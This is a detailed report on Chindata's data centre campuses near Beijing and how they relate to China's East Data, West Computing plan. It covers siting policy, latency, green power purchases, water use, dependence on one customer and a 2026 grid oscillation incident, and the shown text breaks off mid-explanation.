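# Chindata's data centre campuses near Beijing and China's "East Data, West Computing" plan

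## The company and the national plan

Chindata (秦淮数据) is a Chinese company that builds and runs very large data centres. Its northern campuses are within a few hundred kilometres of Beijing, in Huailai county (Hebei province), Lingqiu county (part of the city of Datong in Shanxi province) and the city of Ulanqab (Inner Mongolia). East Data, West Computing (东数西算) is the Chinese government's plan to steer data centres towards chosen regions with cheap land and electricity, and to send them work from the eastern cities. The government launched it in full in February 2022. Huailai is inside one of the plan's zones, Ulanqab is partly inside another, and Datong is outside all of them. Because Chindata chose all three places, it is a fair test of how much the location of data centres depends on the plan and how much on customers and power supply.

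### The company and its owners

Chindata is a third-party operator. Other companies place their computers in its buildings, and Chindata provides the electricity, cooling and upkeep. A data centre's size is usually measured by its IT capacity, the electrical power in megawatts (MW) that it can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and losses. Chindata's customers are mostly large internet companies, cloud providers and telecom carriers, and they generally sign for ten years or more, according to HEC's *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易报告书（草案）摘要* (2026), a draft report on the purchase of Chindata by its new owner, the Chinese manufacturer HEC (东阳光). Revenue in 2025 was 6.37 billion yuan, about 90% of it from a single customer.

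Chindata listed on Nasdaq in 2020, and Bain Capital, the American private-equity firm that controlled it, took it private in 2023. Bain later sold the Chinese business to investors led by HEC, whose main products are electronic components, chemicals and aluminium foil. The sale closed in January 2026. The investors bought the business through a holding company, Dongshu No. 1 (东数一号), whose name contains the characters for "East Data". They put in about 11.5 billion yuan of equity, and the holding company borrowed another 16.8 billion. HEC's listed company paid 3.45 billion yuan for 30% of the holding company. In June 2026 the listed company published terms for buying the other 70% for 8.05 billion yuan, paid entirely in new shares at 19.68 yuan each. It also plans to raise up to 8 billion yuan in cash from outside investors, about two thirds of which would go into three Chindata building projects.

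HEC has not yet completed its purchase of the remaining 70%, which would give it full ownership, so it is still a minority shareholder in the business. The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted the application on 20 July 2026 and sent questions nine days later, and HEC published its answers on 23 September. The application relied on audited figures up to 28 February, which the rules allow a company to use for nine months at most, so they expired on 30 November. HEC's *关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易事项的进展公告* (2026), a progress notice dated 1 December, explains that the exchange suspended its review at HEC's request. HEC expects no serious harm to the deal and will ask the exchange to resume once the auditors have finished. The deal will then still need the exchange's approval and registration by the securities regulator.

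### The problem and the eight hubs

The plan's founding document, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (roughly "implementation scheme for computing hubs"), dates from May 2021. 劉 (2021), in a briefing for the Japanese bank Mizuho, says it was adopted on 24 May and published on 26 May. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, led the work on it.

The planners' problem was that most users and demand are in the big eastern city regions, where data centres compete for land, power and water, while wind, sunshine and cool air are plentiful in the north and west. The scheme also warns that local governments and companies might all rush in at once and build more than anyone needs. Beijing's municipal government was already trying to limit what stayed in the city. Its data centre plan, *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案（2021-2023 年）*, provided for closing outdated sites, merging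 scattered ones and refitting wasteful ones. It reserved new building for computing-heavy, AI and small "edge" centres, and treated the capital, Tianjin and Hebei as one area in which to distribute data centres by function.

In response, the NDRC named eight regions as hubs. Four have many users: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four have plenty of renewable energy and a suitable climate: Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. The hubs contain ten clusters, smaller areas where large data centres are meant to gather. They are Zhangjiakou in Hebei; Wuhu and a zone on the edge of Shanghai in the Yangtze delta; Shaoguan in Guangdong; Tianfu and Chongqing in the south-west; Gui'an in Guizhou; Horinger in Inner Mongolia; Qingyang in Gansu; and Zhongwei in Ningxia. The NDRC and three other central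 departments approved the last four of the eight hubs in February 2022 (Fan, 2022, *Four national computing hubs set to foster growth*).

The plan divides work among the hubs by how long each task can wait, so not all computing is meant to go west. The northern and western hubs take background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup, which the planners call non-real-time work. The hubs near users keep work that needs a quick network, such as industrial internet and telemedicine (China Daily, 2022), though even there the data centres are supposed to move gradually out of the largest cities. The 2021 scheme also placed AI inference, the running of finished models for users, among the quick-response jobs for clusters.

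The plan calls for data centres outside the eight hubs to serve local demand at a moderate scale and connect to the nearest hub. The planners left room to add hubs later.

The NDRC and its partners promised to help approved cluster projects obtain energy quotas, the permits that limit how much energy a site may use, and to concentrate new internet exchange points in the hubs. These commitments are valuable to Chindata, whose product is mostly electricity and a network connection, though the scheme set no fixed amounts.

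### Targets for efficiency, use and green power

The first scheme had few figures. The Chinese government added more in July 2024 in its *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an action plan for greener data centres. Three measures recur in the action plan.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Utilisation is the share of a data centre in use. The Beijing municipal government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data centre terms, defines it as racks in use divided by total racks, while some operators count power instead. Green power is electricity from wind, solar or other renewable sources. A data centre can receive it directly or buy it by contract or certificate.

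The ministries set these goals for the end of 2025:

- an average PUE below 1.5 across the country, no more than 1.25 in new or expanded large data centres, and no more than 1.2 in hub projects
- utilisation of at least 60% across the country
- more than 80% green power in new data centres in the hubs
- more than 60% of the country's new computing power in the hubs

The difference between these PUE figures amounts to a lot of electricity at this scale. A campus whose computers draw 100 MW takes 120 MW from the grid at a PUE of 1.2 and 150 MW at 1.5. Over a year at full load, the extra 30 MW comes to about 260 million kilowatt-hours.

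The same action plan encourages data centres to trade in green electricity and certificates, so a site can meet an 80% green power target through these trades while its computers run on whatever the local grid supplies. The plan mentions direct lines from wind and solar farms only as an option for regions to explore.

The ministries called for a "rigid constraint" on siting, but the rule only gives the clusters priority for new large data centres. Under a firmer provision, a city should in principle plan no more large data centres if its existing ones have been open for more than a year and fewer than half their racks are in use.

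All these deadlines have passed. The action plan's goal for 2030 is only to reach an advanced international level, with no PUE figure. According to HEC's summary, a May 2026 plan on AI and energy aims for a world-leading supply of clean power to AI computing by 2030. The 2024 figures are therefore still more useful for judging a particular campus.

A separate policy, *算力互联互通行动计划* (an action plan for connecting computing resources), covers sending the computing work itself. The government wants the leading computing companies to link their public capacity by 2026, and wants common standards for nearly all public capacity by 2028. This probably matters less to Chindata, which rents halls to customers who decide what to run in them.

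### How the three sites stand to the plan

The hubs follow provincial boundaries, but the clusters cover much smaller areas, so knowing which city a campus is in is not enough to tell whether it is inside a cluster.

| Site | In a hub? | In a cluster? | Role under the 2021 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huailai, Hebei | Yes, Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Yes, in the starting area of the Zhangjiakou cluster | Large-scale computing for nearby cities, including quick-response work |
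| Lingqiu, Datong, Shanxi | No | No | Local demand at a moderate scale |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Yes, Inner Mongolia | In part: the Jining Big Data Industrial Park belongs to the Horinger cluster | Work from the whole country that can wait |

In 2022, the news site Huanqiu (环球网) reported that Huailai County had become part of the area where the Zhangjiakou cluster was to start (*抢抓京津冀协同发展等机遇 河北怀来推进大数据产业发展*).

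The Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), a set of support measures, describes the Horinger cluster as consisting of Horinger New Area and the Jining park in Ulanqab. The rest of Ulanqab is in the hub but outside the cluster. The regional government wants new data centres of 3,000 standard racks or more to go inside the cluster, and withholds its support from projects that do not comply.

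Of Chindata's campuses near Beijing, Lingqiu fits the plan least well. It is in Shanxi, which borders Hebei and Inner Mongolia but belongs to neither hub. A very large campus there, serving a national internet company, is hard to reconcile with "local demand at a moderate scale". The scheme does not forbid such a campus, but a developer in Lingqiu cannot count on the help with energy quotas that the NDRC offered to cluster projects.

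Chindata's newest subsidiaries suggest that the clusters have some influence on where it expands. After February 2026 the group set up or took over four subsidiaries, in Ulanqab, Shaoguan, Zhongwei and Yichang. None of the four companies had begun business by the June report. The first three cities all contain a cluster or part of one. However, HEC, the new owner, says it already has industrial bases and access to clean energy in Ulanqab, Shaoguan and Yichang. Of the three cities with clusters, only Zhongwei is not on HEC's list.

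### What distance does to latency

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel to a data centre and back. It is the physical reason for keeping some work near users. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so 100 km of cable takes half a millisecond in each direction and adds 1 millisecond to a round trip:

round trip in milliseconds = 2 × cable length in km ÷ 200

Cables follow roads and railways, so the estimates below assume that they are 1.5 to 2 times as long as the straight-line distance. For Huailai, the lower distance is the 50 km that 环球网 gives from Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and the higher is roughly the distance from central Beijing to the county town. The distances for the other two places are approximate map distances from central Beijing.

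| Site | Straight line | Likely cable length | Round trip in the fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huailai | 50–90 km | 75–180 km | 0.8–1.8 ms |
| Lingqiu | 190 km | 285–380 km | 2.9–3.8 ms |
| Ulanqab | 300 km | 450–600 km | 4.5–6 ms |

Switches and routers add further delay. Huanqiu reported a network latency of under 4 milliseconds between Huailai and Beijing, of which the equipment could account for 2 or 3 milliseconds. Adding 3 milliseconds gives a latency of about 6 or 7 milliseconds for Lingqiu and between 7 and 9 for Ulanqab.

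The 2021 scheme limits one-way network delay to 20 milliseconds for clusters and 10 for data centres inside cities, which handle the most urgent jobs. The equivalent round-trip limits are 40 and 20 milliseconds. All three sites are well under the stricter round-trip limit, including Ulanqab, which is in a region the planners set aside for work that can wait.

Most everyday uses would tolerate any of these delays. A 9-millisecond delay does not disrupt a web search, a payment or a video call, and a chatbot usually takes far longer than that to produce its first word. Training an AI model is even less sensitive, since the chips exchange data inside the campus and users in Beijing only send the job and collect the result. But high-frequency traders compete over microseconds, so they keep their machines beside the exchange. Delay also matters to companies that keep two live copies of a database,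 because each change must wait until the distant copy confirms it. Engineers usually keep such pairs within about 100 km of cable, which suits the nearer parts of Huailai but rules out Lingqiu and Ulanqab.

Latency is more of an obstacle at greater distances. Gui'an in Guizhou is about 1,700 km from Beijing, and on the same assumptions a round trip takes 26 to 34 milliseconds in the fibre alone. That is still within the limit for clusters, but it leaves little time for delays from equipment or indirect cable routes. The scheme calls for direct links between clusters and major cities to reduce these detours. Latency explains rather little about Chindata's three campuses, though it does give Huailai an advantage in a narrow class of work.

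### Measuring the plan's effects

It is hard to tell what the plan has changed, because the planners chose places that already suited data centres. They picked hubs by energy supply, industry, market and climate, which a company would also consider. The plan cannot have caused the early growth in Huailai, where seven data centres with 600,000 servers were already running by the end of 2021, before the February approvals, according to 环球网. Chindata was among the companies that had arrived by then.

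A simple comparison of before and after has another flaw. Revenue in the whole Chinese data centre market rose from 170 billion yuan in 2021 to 326 billion in 2025, on figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that HEC quotes, so a hub could have doubled in size without gaining any ground. Economists usually deal with this by comparing changes:

effect = (change in hub cities) − (change in similar cities outside the hubs)

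Comparing places inside and outside the plan works only if the two groups would have grown alike without it, which is doubtful when officials picked the hubs for their prospects. Lingqiu would also complicate such a study, because it would count as outside the plan even though its growth may come from the same customer that fills data halls inside the hubs.

*国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (李, 王 and colleagues, 2024) presents an index of green computing in the hubs, built at Tsinghua University. The index combines indicators of how efficient the computing equipment is, how much energy the buildings save and how clean the power supply is. It can show which hub does better on these measures, but it covers only hubs, so it cannot compare them with data centres elsewhere. One of the two institutes behind it is also a research centre named after Horinger, the cluster in Inner Mongolia, and that cluster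 has an obvious interest in the result.

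## Huailai: computing next door to Beijing

Huailai county borders Beijing on the north-west and belongs to Zhangjiakou, the Hebei city that gives the surrounding cluster its name. In 2017, four years before the NDRC and its partners published the hub scheme, Chindata began its first project there, with a planned investment of 6 billion yuan. By 2024 the company had invested 14.6 billion yuan in Huailai, and its IT capacity there had grown from 20 MW to nearly 500 MW, according to figures published in 2025.

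### How large the sites are

Other published figures for Huailai are much lower, mostly because they cover less. Data Centre Magazine (2025) gives 75 MW for HQPark, a single data centre. 睿思网's *两度IPO未果之后* (2026), an article from a Chinese site on property and infrastructure investment, gives more than 200 MW for the first phase of Chindata's headquarters base, including halls still under construction. HQPark is probably part of that base.

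Chindata's own total for Zhangjiakou was 324 MW at the end of 2022. This must also have included unfinished buildings, because the company claimed another 308 MW in Datong at the time but had only 517 MW in service in the whole Beijing area.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | 2025 | One data centre, HQPark |
| Over 200 MW | 2026 | First phase of the headquarters base, running or under construction |
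| 324 MW | End of 2022 | All Chindata capacity in Zhangjiakou, including some under construction |
| Nearly 500 MW | 2024 | All Chindata capacity in Huailai |

The highest figure is plausible given the money spent. Dividing 14.6 billion yuan by the roughly 480 MW that Chindata added gives about 30 million yuan per megawatt. In January 2026 another operator, Zhongjin Data, signed a deal for a 360 MW park in Huailai costing roughly 8 billion yuan, according to the infrastructure news site Seetao. That is about 22 million yuan per megawatt.

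HEC wants to spend 417 million yuan of its planned fundraising on a Chindata "zero-carbon data centre base", but its June filing gives no location. Even if the base is in Huailai, the money would pay for less than 20 MW at these costs.

### Why the work left Beijing but stayed close

Beijing has made it difficult to build large data centres inside the city. In its plan for 2021 to 2023, the municipal government banned new and expanded data centres in the two central districts, except for small edge centres. In the next ring, which includes the technology district of Haidian, companies could generally only replace old data centres with better ones. In the outer districts, companies could build some new cloud data centres if the centres had a PUE of 1.3 or less, supplied at least 6 kW to each rack and used no more than a fifth of their rack power for storage.

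The city also set a minimum tax contribution for data centres that serve other companies, which is Chindata's business. The minimum was 80,000 yuan per rack per year in the centre, 50,000 in the next ring and 30,000 in the outer districts. A 100 MW campus would have almost 17,000 racks of 6 kW each, so even at the lowest rate it would have to generate about 500 million yuan of tax a year. Taxes on the business that the racks support count towards the total, which helps a company running its own profitable services on them more than one storing backups.

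The same plan directed data centres serving new demand to the area around the capital, and named Huailai and Zhangbei, another Zhangjiakou county, as suitable places. Chindata chose Huailai in 2017, before the plan was issued. But Beijing had been restricting inefficient data centres since the mid-2010s through its catalogue of prohibited industries, so companies could already see that large sites would have to go elsewhere.

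Huailai had land for big campuses, and Chindata could build on it quickly with prefabricated parts. The company has delivered a 36 MW data centre in China within six months of breaking ground. The cold climate also reduces cooling costs, because outside air can provide much of the cooling for a large part of the year. Chindata reported an average PUE of 1.21 across its data centres in 2019, in its own entry in a project database run by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The average for all data centres in Zhangjiakou is about 1.25, according to 睿思网. That average would just meet the 2025 limit for new large data centres but not the stricter limit for hub projects, although it includes older buildings.

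Huailai is also close enough to serve nearly any customer in Beijing. 睿思网 gives a one-way delay of less than 1 millisecond over the telecom carriers' direct lines, or less than 2 milliseconds for a round trip. These figures probably leave out some of the delay from customers' own equipment.

### How a data centre buys wind and solar power

Zhangjiakou has some of the best wind in northern China, but a data centre there could not at first choose a wind farm as its supplier. Companies normally bought a general mix of electricity from the grid company at a price the government set. Alibaba and Chindata worked with the city government on a "four-party" scheme to get round this, according to Greenpeace's *绿色云端 2020* (2020), a ranking of Chinese internet companies by their use of renewable energy. The four parties were the government, the grid company, the generators and the users. Officials decided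 which users could take part, and the grid company arranged sales to them from wind farms with power they could not otherwise sell.

A national market followed. China began a pilot for trading green power in September 2021, and in January 2022 two central departments set a goal of bringing all new renewable energy into market trading by 2030, as Greenpeace's *绿色云端 2022* (2022) recounts. A purchase now works roughly like this:

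1. The data centre company, or an electricity retailer acting for it, agrees with a wind or solar farm on an amount of power for a given period. They set one price for the electricity and another for its environmental value.
2. They submit the contract to a power exchange, and the grid operator checks that the network can handle the trade.
3. The farm feeds its electricity into the grid. The data centre takes whatever it needs from the grid and pays a transmission charge.
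4. After each month, the exchange compares the amount in the contract, the farm's output and the data centre's consumption. Only the smallest of the three counts as green power.
5. The data centre company receives a green certificate for every 1,000 kilowatt-hours, which it can use to support its claim.

Suppose a data centre contracts to buy 50 million kilowatt-hours from a wind farm and uses 70 million, but the farm produces only 40 million. The company can count 40 million as green, and the other 30 million comes from its ordinary supply. It could cover that gap by buying certificates without the electricity they were issued for.

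Chindata bought 100 million kilowatt-hours in the first nationwide trade. It described itself as the largest buyer in its industry, but that much electricity would run a 100 MW campus at a PUE of 1.2 for only about five weeks.

### What the renewable share means

A data centre runs on the grid's mix of power, whatever electricity its owner buys, and near Huailai that mix includes a lot of coal. DC Hub's directory entry *Chindata Huailai Hyperscale A* lists 4,575 MW of generating capacity within about 50 km, of which 69% is coal, 15% wind and 14% solar.

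Coal's share of the electricity produced is probably higher still, because coal plants can run at any hour. If coal plants run at an average of 50% of their capacity, wind farms at 27% and solar farms at 15%, coal produces more than 80% of the local total. But the 50 km circle leaves out the large wind farms on the Zhangbei plateau, which also feed the regional grid, so this figure is not an estimate of coal's share of the electricity Huailai's data centres use.

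A data centre needs almost the same amount of power at every hour, while wind and solar output varies. Under monthly accounting, surplus wind power from a windy night can offset coal power used on a calm evening. A data centre company could therefore buy green power for all its consumption and still depend on coal for many hours of the year.

The climate benefit depends on what would have happened to the wind power otherwise. If a wind farm would have shut down turbines for lack of buyers, a new data centre can use that power without any extra coal being burned. A long contract can also help a developer finance a new farm. But if the farm already had a buyer, the data centre company has mostly taken over the right to call the power green, and other plants must generate more to meet the data centre's demand.

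Chindata reported that renewable energy made up 37% of its supply in 2019 and, in its annual results, about 51% in 2020. It has set a target of 100%. The company calculated both figures itself. They cover the whole group, so they do not show how much green power Huailai used, and they predate most of the growth there. They also do not show how much of the renewable energy came from contracts with wind and solar farms and how much from certificates.

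GDS (2025), a large Chinese rival, has published that breakdown. It reported 40% renewable energy for 2024 and bought 64% of that directly as green power, so direct purchases covered about 26% of its total consumption. This breakdown is more useful than a single percentage, and much more useful than the statement in Data Center Map's *HOYINN (Huailai)* that Hoyinn's Huailai campus is powered entirely by renewable energy.

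### Water in a dry county

Huailai gets only about 400 mm of rain a year. It lies beside the Guanting Reservoir, one of Beijing's reserve water sources, so heavy water use by data centres would affect the capital too.

Many data centres save electricity by evaporating water to carry heat away. A litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat as it evaporates, so a data centre cooled entirely this way needs around 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. At full load, a 75 MW site such as HQPark would evaporate about 110 cubic metres an hour. Average use over a year should be well below that, because cold air can replace evaporation in winter.

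Chindata installed its first wastewater recycling system at the Huailai headquarters park. The system forces 40 cubic metres of salty water an hour through a membrane and recovers at least 60%. Chindata says it recycles more than half of the park's wastewater. Recycling is worthwhile, but the percentage excludes water that has already evaporated, which may be most of what the park consumes. An annual total in cubic metres would be better evidence of the effect on local supplies.

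The company has also developed a waterless cooling system for dry parts of northern China. Such systems generally need more electricity in hot weather, which raises the PUE. The government's emphasis on PUE could therefore encourage companies to use more water, although Beijing's plan requires data centres to monitor both PUE and water use.

### A crowded area

By early 2026 Zhangjiakou had 49 data centres with 810,000 standard racks in operation, according to provincial figures cited by 睿思网. At 2.5 kW per rack, the usual standard in Chinese official statistics, that was about 2,000 MW of capacity, roughly a quarter of it at Chindata's Huailai sites.

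According to sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, Alibaba arrived before Chindata, opening a data centre in Zhangbei in 2016. Alibaba now has five projects there, with a total investment of 22 billion yuan and plans for 380,000 servers. *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines one AI site using satellite images of its buildings and cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 169 MW of IT capacity and as much AI computing capacity as 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Construction began in May 2024, and Epoch AI expected the last three of the site's six buildings to be ready in January 2026.

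Epoch AI thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export limits. An H20 has roughly a seventh of the H100's computing speed, so the site would hold more than 200,000 H20s. The use of weaker chips helps explain why Chinese AI companies need so much electricity for a given amount of computing.

Huailai has attracted many operators. Tencent has two data centres there, each with room for over 300,000 servers, according to Baxtel's directory entry *Tencent*. The warehouse and property company GLP is spending 10 billion yuan on another, which will have more than 15,000 cabinets when complete. Baxtel's *GLP* dates its first building to 2024. Caixin's *Chinese Industrial Hub Stakes Future on Green, High-Tech* (2025) describes a 20 billion yuan computing centre that a renewable energy company is building elsewhere in Zhangjiakou, within an hour of Beijing by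 train.

Foreign investors are interested too. In October 2026 China's competition regulator published a notice that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, was buying 80% of a Huailai data centre company from the Chinese operator Zhonglian Data. Zhonglian will keep 20% and share control. The project cost about 3.3 billion yuan. Construction started in September 2024, only 32 days after the project was first approved. Zhonglian has a second park in Zhangjiakou, and CNISP Group's *Resources*, a page on Zhonglian's own website, gives the two parks a combined planned capacity of 410 MW.

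The notice did not include a price for the GIC deal, and the companies have not disclosed how many racks are in use or who the customers are. 睿思网 infers that GIC wants to serve companies leaving Beijing for cheaper power and rent. That is a reasonable guess, but the purchase alone is weak evidence of strong demand. Zhonglian is also raising cash from a recently built data centre and passing on most of the risk that it will stand partly empty. Chindata's long contracts protect it better from this risk, though it will face more competition when they expire.

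### An extension of Beijing's market

Huailai mostly extends Beijing's own data centre market. Companies moved there while Beijing was restricting new sites, and they stayed close enough to serve the same customers. sinocities similarly argues that Zhangjiakou's location suits private companies as well as the national strategy. Chindata's chief executive, Wu Huapeng, says the company was among the first to build in the plan's hub regions, although its first Huailai project is older than the hub.

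The best evidence against this view is that some of the work in Huailai does not need to be near Beijing. Chinese state television reported on an AI cluster in the county with over 200,000 servers, many of them training models for internet companies, according to GMT8 Press' *Calculate together to meet the great opportunity* (2026). The cluster uses an average of over 1,000 MW. That is about twice Chindata's reported capacity in Huailai, so the cluster probably belongs to another operator or includes several campuses.

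Companies that train models in Huailai rather than farther west presumably value other things about being near Beijing, such as easy access for engineers and the option to use the same halls later for work that needs fast responses. Adding servers is also simpler where a company already has buildings and network lines. These advantages don't depend on a national plan, although hub status may also have helped operators since 2022, alongside the AI boom.

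*Beijing-Zhangjiakou, CN* (Berka, John and Flores Soto, 2026), an atlas from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, describes the area as a long-standing source of food and energy for the capital that is now becoming a major computing site. Huailai's data centres continue that relationship. The demand for land, power and water has moved out of Beijing and is met by Hebei, while many of the users and company headquarters remain in the capital.

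## Lingqiu in Datong: a campus built for one customer

Chindata's campus in Lingqiu county is in the Taihang Mountains of north-eastern Shanxi, about 190 km from central Beijing. It is outside the national plan's hubs and clusters, but at the end of 2022 it was nearly as large as the company's sites in Zhangjiakou. Its Chinese name, 环首都·太行山能源信息技术产业基地, means roughly "Taihang Mountain energy and information technology base for the capital region".

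### From one building to phase 11

Chindata opened the first data centre in Lingqiu on 25 October 2020, seven months before the NDRC published the hub scheme. It had an IT capacity of 50 MW, and Chindata Group (2020) called it the largest single hyperscale data centre in Asia. A single server room could take more than 18 MW. The company designed the cooling for AI racks drawing 40 kW each, 16 times the power of a standard rack in Chinese official statistics. At that density, 1,250 racks would use the building's entire capacity.

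The campus started with its own 110 kV substation and a 35 kV backup. In February 2023 Chindata added a 220 kV substation with a capacity of 360 MW, built in six months. At the company's average PUE of 1.21, 360 MW from the grid would power just under 300 MW of computers, plus their cooling. That is close to the 308 MW Chindata claimed in Datong at the end of 2022. But operators normally keep some transformers in reserve, so the substation's rating is a poor guide to how much power the campus uses.

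More recent capacity figures cover the whole company. By the end of October 2026 Chindata had more than 1,600 MW running or under construction in China and plans for over 8,000 MW, according to an article from HEC's side based on interviews with Chindata staff. Customers were using more than 90% of the capacity in service.

Lingqiu has probably grown well beyond 308 MW. Chindata originally planned seven phases on about 166 hectares, according to Baxtel, and HEC now wants to raise 2.4 billion yuan for phases 10 and 11. That sum would pay for about 80 to 110 MW at the 22 to 30 million yuan per megawatt that operators have spent in Huailai.

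### Who Customer A is

Chindata depends on one customer to an unusual degree, even for a company that builds for internet giants. HEC's June filing calls it only "Customer A" and gives these shares of Chindata's revenue:

| Period | Customer A | Next four customers together | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 90.1% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| January–February 2026 | 90.2% | 9.0% | 0.8% |

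Customer A therefore paid Chindata about 5.7 billion yuan in 2025.

Customer A is very likely ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin. When Chindata was listed on Nasdaq, it named ByteDance in its filings as its largest customer and the source of most of its revenue. Chindata's contracts mostly run for ten years or more, so many of those signed then should still be in force. For Customer A to be another company, ByteDance would have had to shrink to less than a tenth of Chindata's revenue within a few years, while a newcomer took over nearly all the rest.

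The customer's identity is still an inference. A telecom carrier might sign a contract and resell the space to an internet company, in which case the customer in the accounts would not be the company using the servers.

The revenue shares also cover all of Chindata's sites, so they do not directly show who uses Lingqiu, but other customers could fill only part of the campus. If Lingqiu brings in a fifth of Chindata's revenue, roughly in line with its old capacity figure, Customer A would still account for half of the revenue there even if every other customer were only in Lingqiu. If the others are spread across Chindata's sites, Customer A's share in Lingqiu is probably close to 90%.

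### ByteDance's own campus nearby

ByteDance has also built its own data centres in this part of Datong. Its cloud subsidiary, Volcengine (火山引擎), has a campus called the Taihang Computing Center in neighbouring Guangling county, about 29 km from Chindata's. Baxtel lists a dozen facilities there.

The second phase is large enough to need its own 220 kV substation. The city's environment bureau, 大同市生态环境局, granted the environmental permit in *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025). The substation will have three transformers of 150 MVA each, two in use and one spare, and will connect to two existing substations by separate lines, 10 km and 35 km long. The two working transformers could supply at most 300 MW, enough for about 250 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.2. This phase alone could therefore be nearly as large as Chindata's whole Datong operation was in 2022.

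At this distance, ByteDance could use the two campuses almost as one. A round trip through the fibre takes about half a millisecond, which is short enough for the company to keep live copies of the same database at both sites.

ByteDance's investment in Guangling suggests that the area suits ByteDance as well as Chindata, but it does not prove that ByteDance chose Lingqiu for Chindata. Chindata may have found the land and power first, and ByteDance may have expanded nearby after seeing that the location worked. Still, ByteDance probably had at least a veto over the location. HEC describes Chindata's customers as needing large, customised facilities, and a company would be unlikely to build hundreds of megawatts of capacity in a mountain county without a tenant in mind.

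Power supply is another plausible reason. Datong is a coal city with growing wind and solar power, and it produces electricity for other regions. In October 2026 China News Service reported on a 1,000 kV line that will carry power from Datong through Huailai to southern Tianjin from June 2027. Computers in Lingqiu can use electricity near where it is produced, and only their data has to travel to Beijing. The national plan uses the same reasoning, but Chindata and its customer acted on it before the plan existed, in a place the plan did not later designate.

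### Why the customer stays, and how it could leave

HEC lists the dependence on Customer A as a risk. If the customer cut its orders or changed supplier when its contracts ended, Chindata would lose most of its revenue but keep its buildings and debts. Based on figures in HEC's audit report on the holding company, the loan it took out to buy Chindata costs about 660 million yuan a year in interest, about a tenth of Chindata's 2025 revenue. The purchase price of 28 billion yuan included 16.3 billion of goodwill, the amount paid above the fair value of the assets HEC could identify. HEC would have to write down some of that goodwill if Chindata's prospects worsened.

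More reassuringly, according to the same filing, customers tend to stay because moving data is difficult and expensive. A company leaving a campus has to pay for space in two places during the move, keep its services running and copy everything it has stored. Copying one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) over a one-terabit-per-second connection would take about three months. Few sites could also take in a customer of this size at short notice.

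Both views are reasonable, one in the short term and the other in the long term. ByteDance is unlikely to leave suddenly, but it could more easily leave gradually, because companies replace servers every few years and can put the new ones in another building. ByteDance has its own campus 29 km away, so it would not need another landlord.

The long contracts slow this down but don't rule it out. Chindata calculates its revenue from the customer's actual use and an agreed unit price, so a contract fully protects its income only if it also sets a minimum payment. The auditors spread the value of Chindata's customer relationships over ten years, an accounting estimate of how long they will bring in money. If Chindata signed ten-year contracts for the first Lingqiu building when it opened, they will expire around 2030. The price ByteDance accepts then will show the strength of the relationship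 better than its current share of Chindata's revenue does.

### The grid oscillation of April 2026

In April 2026 Lin Kai, an engineer at Lingqiu, noticed that some transformers were making a broken beeping sound instead of their usual steady hum, and that the lights in the equipment rooms were flickering. At first the symptoms went away by themselves, and staff took them for an ordinary grid disturbance. Voltage changes stayed below the alarm limits, and the monitoring system detected no abnormal harmonics (distortions at whole multiples of the grid's 50 Hz frequency). Staff tried switching capacitors in and out and rearranging the campus's supply lines, but the problem came back.

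On 26 April a wideband oscillation spread across the Datong grid. In this type of oscillation, voltage, current and power swing repeatedly at frequencies other than the grid's normal one. If the swings persist, they can overheat equipment and twist the shafts of power station turbines back and forth until the shafts crack. In the worst case, power stations disconnect and cause a large blackout.

The grid's dispatchers traced the oscillation's energy flow to lines at Chindata's 110 kV substation. They told the company to move the load off the 110 kV line immediately and onto diesel generators. The line was carrying 80 MW of computing load, and it was just before the May Day holiday, when the customer had asked for extra reliability. Chindata disconnected the load, and the oscillation soon came under control.

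Chindata had planned to use its generators for short power cuts, but now they had to run for weeks. The company and the grid operator agreed on a daily routine. At 6 a.m. staff moved part of the load to diesel, one room at a time, and at 6 p.m. they moved it back to the grid so they could service the generators overnight. The hours suggest that the grid was more vulnerable by day. Solar farms may have been the reason, since they produce power through electronic inverters, which can also contribute to oscillations.

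Li Mingjiang, Chindata's chief operating officer, estimated the extra fuel cost at more than 40 million yuan, before maintenance and staff. Diesel power probably cost about 1.1 yuan more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, assuming 0.22 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour at 7 yuan a litre. At that rate, 40 million yuan would cover the extra cost of about 36 million kilowatt-hours, which would take about 8 million litres of diesel. That is an average of 45 MW for 12 hours a day over 66 days, which is consistent with staff having moved only part of the load. The extra fuel cost was less than 1% of Chindata's annual revenue, and an interruption to its main customer's servers could have done far more damage.

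### How backup equipment can feed an oscillation

Chindata brought in specialists from the grid company, Tsinghua University, the China Electric Power Research Institute and Huawei. They compared when changes occurred on campus with the grid's measurements, built simulations and tested equipment. By 18 May they had found that the campus's UPS units, the battery-backed equipment that keeps computers running when the grid fails, had amplified the oscillation. The units had negative damping in a particular frequency band, which had this effect when combined with grid conditions in April.

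A simplified model shows how negative damping can arise. A large UPS usually converts alternating current from the grid into direct current, and then back into alternating current for the servers. Batteries connect to the middle stage. The servers need the same power whatever the grid voltage is, so the UPS adjusts the current it draws:

current = P ÷ V

Here P is the constant power and V is the voltage. When the voltage falls, the current rises. For small changes, the ratio of the change in voltage to the change in current is called the incremental resistance, and in this model it is negative:

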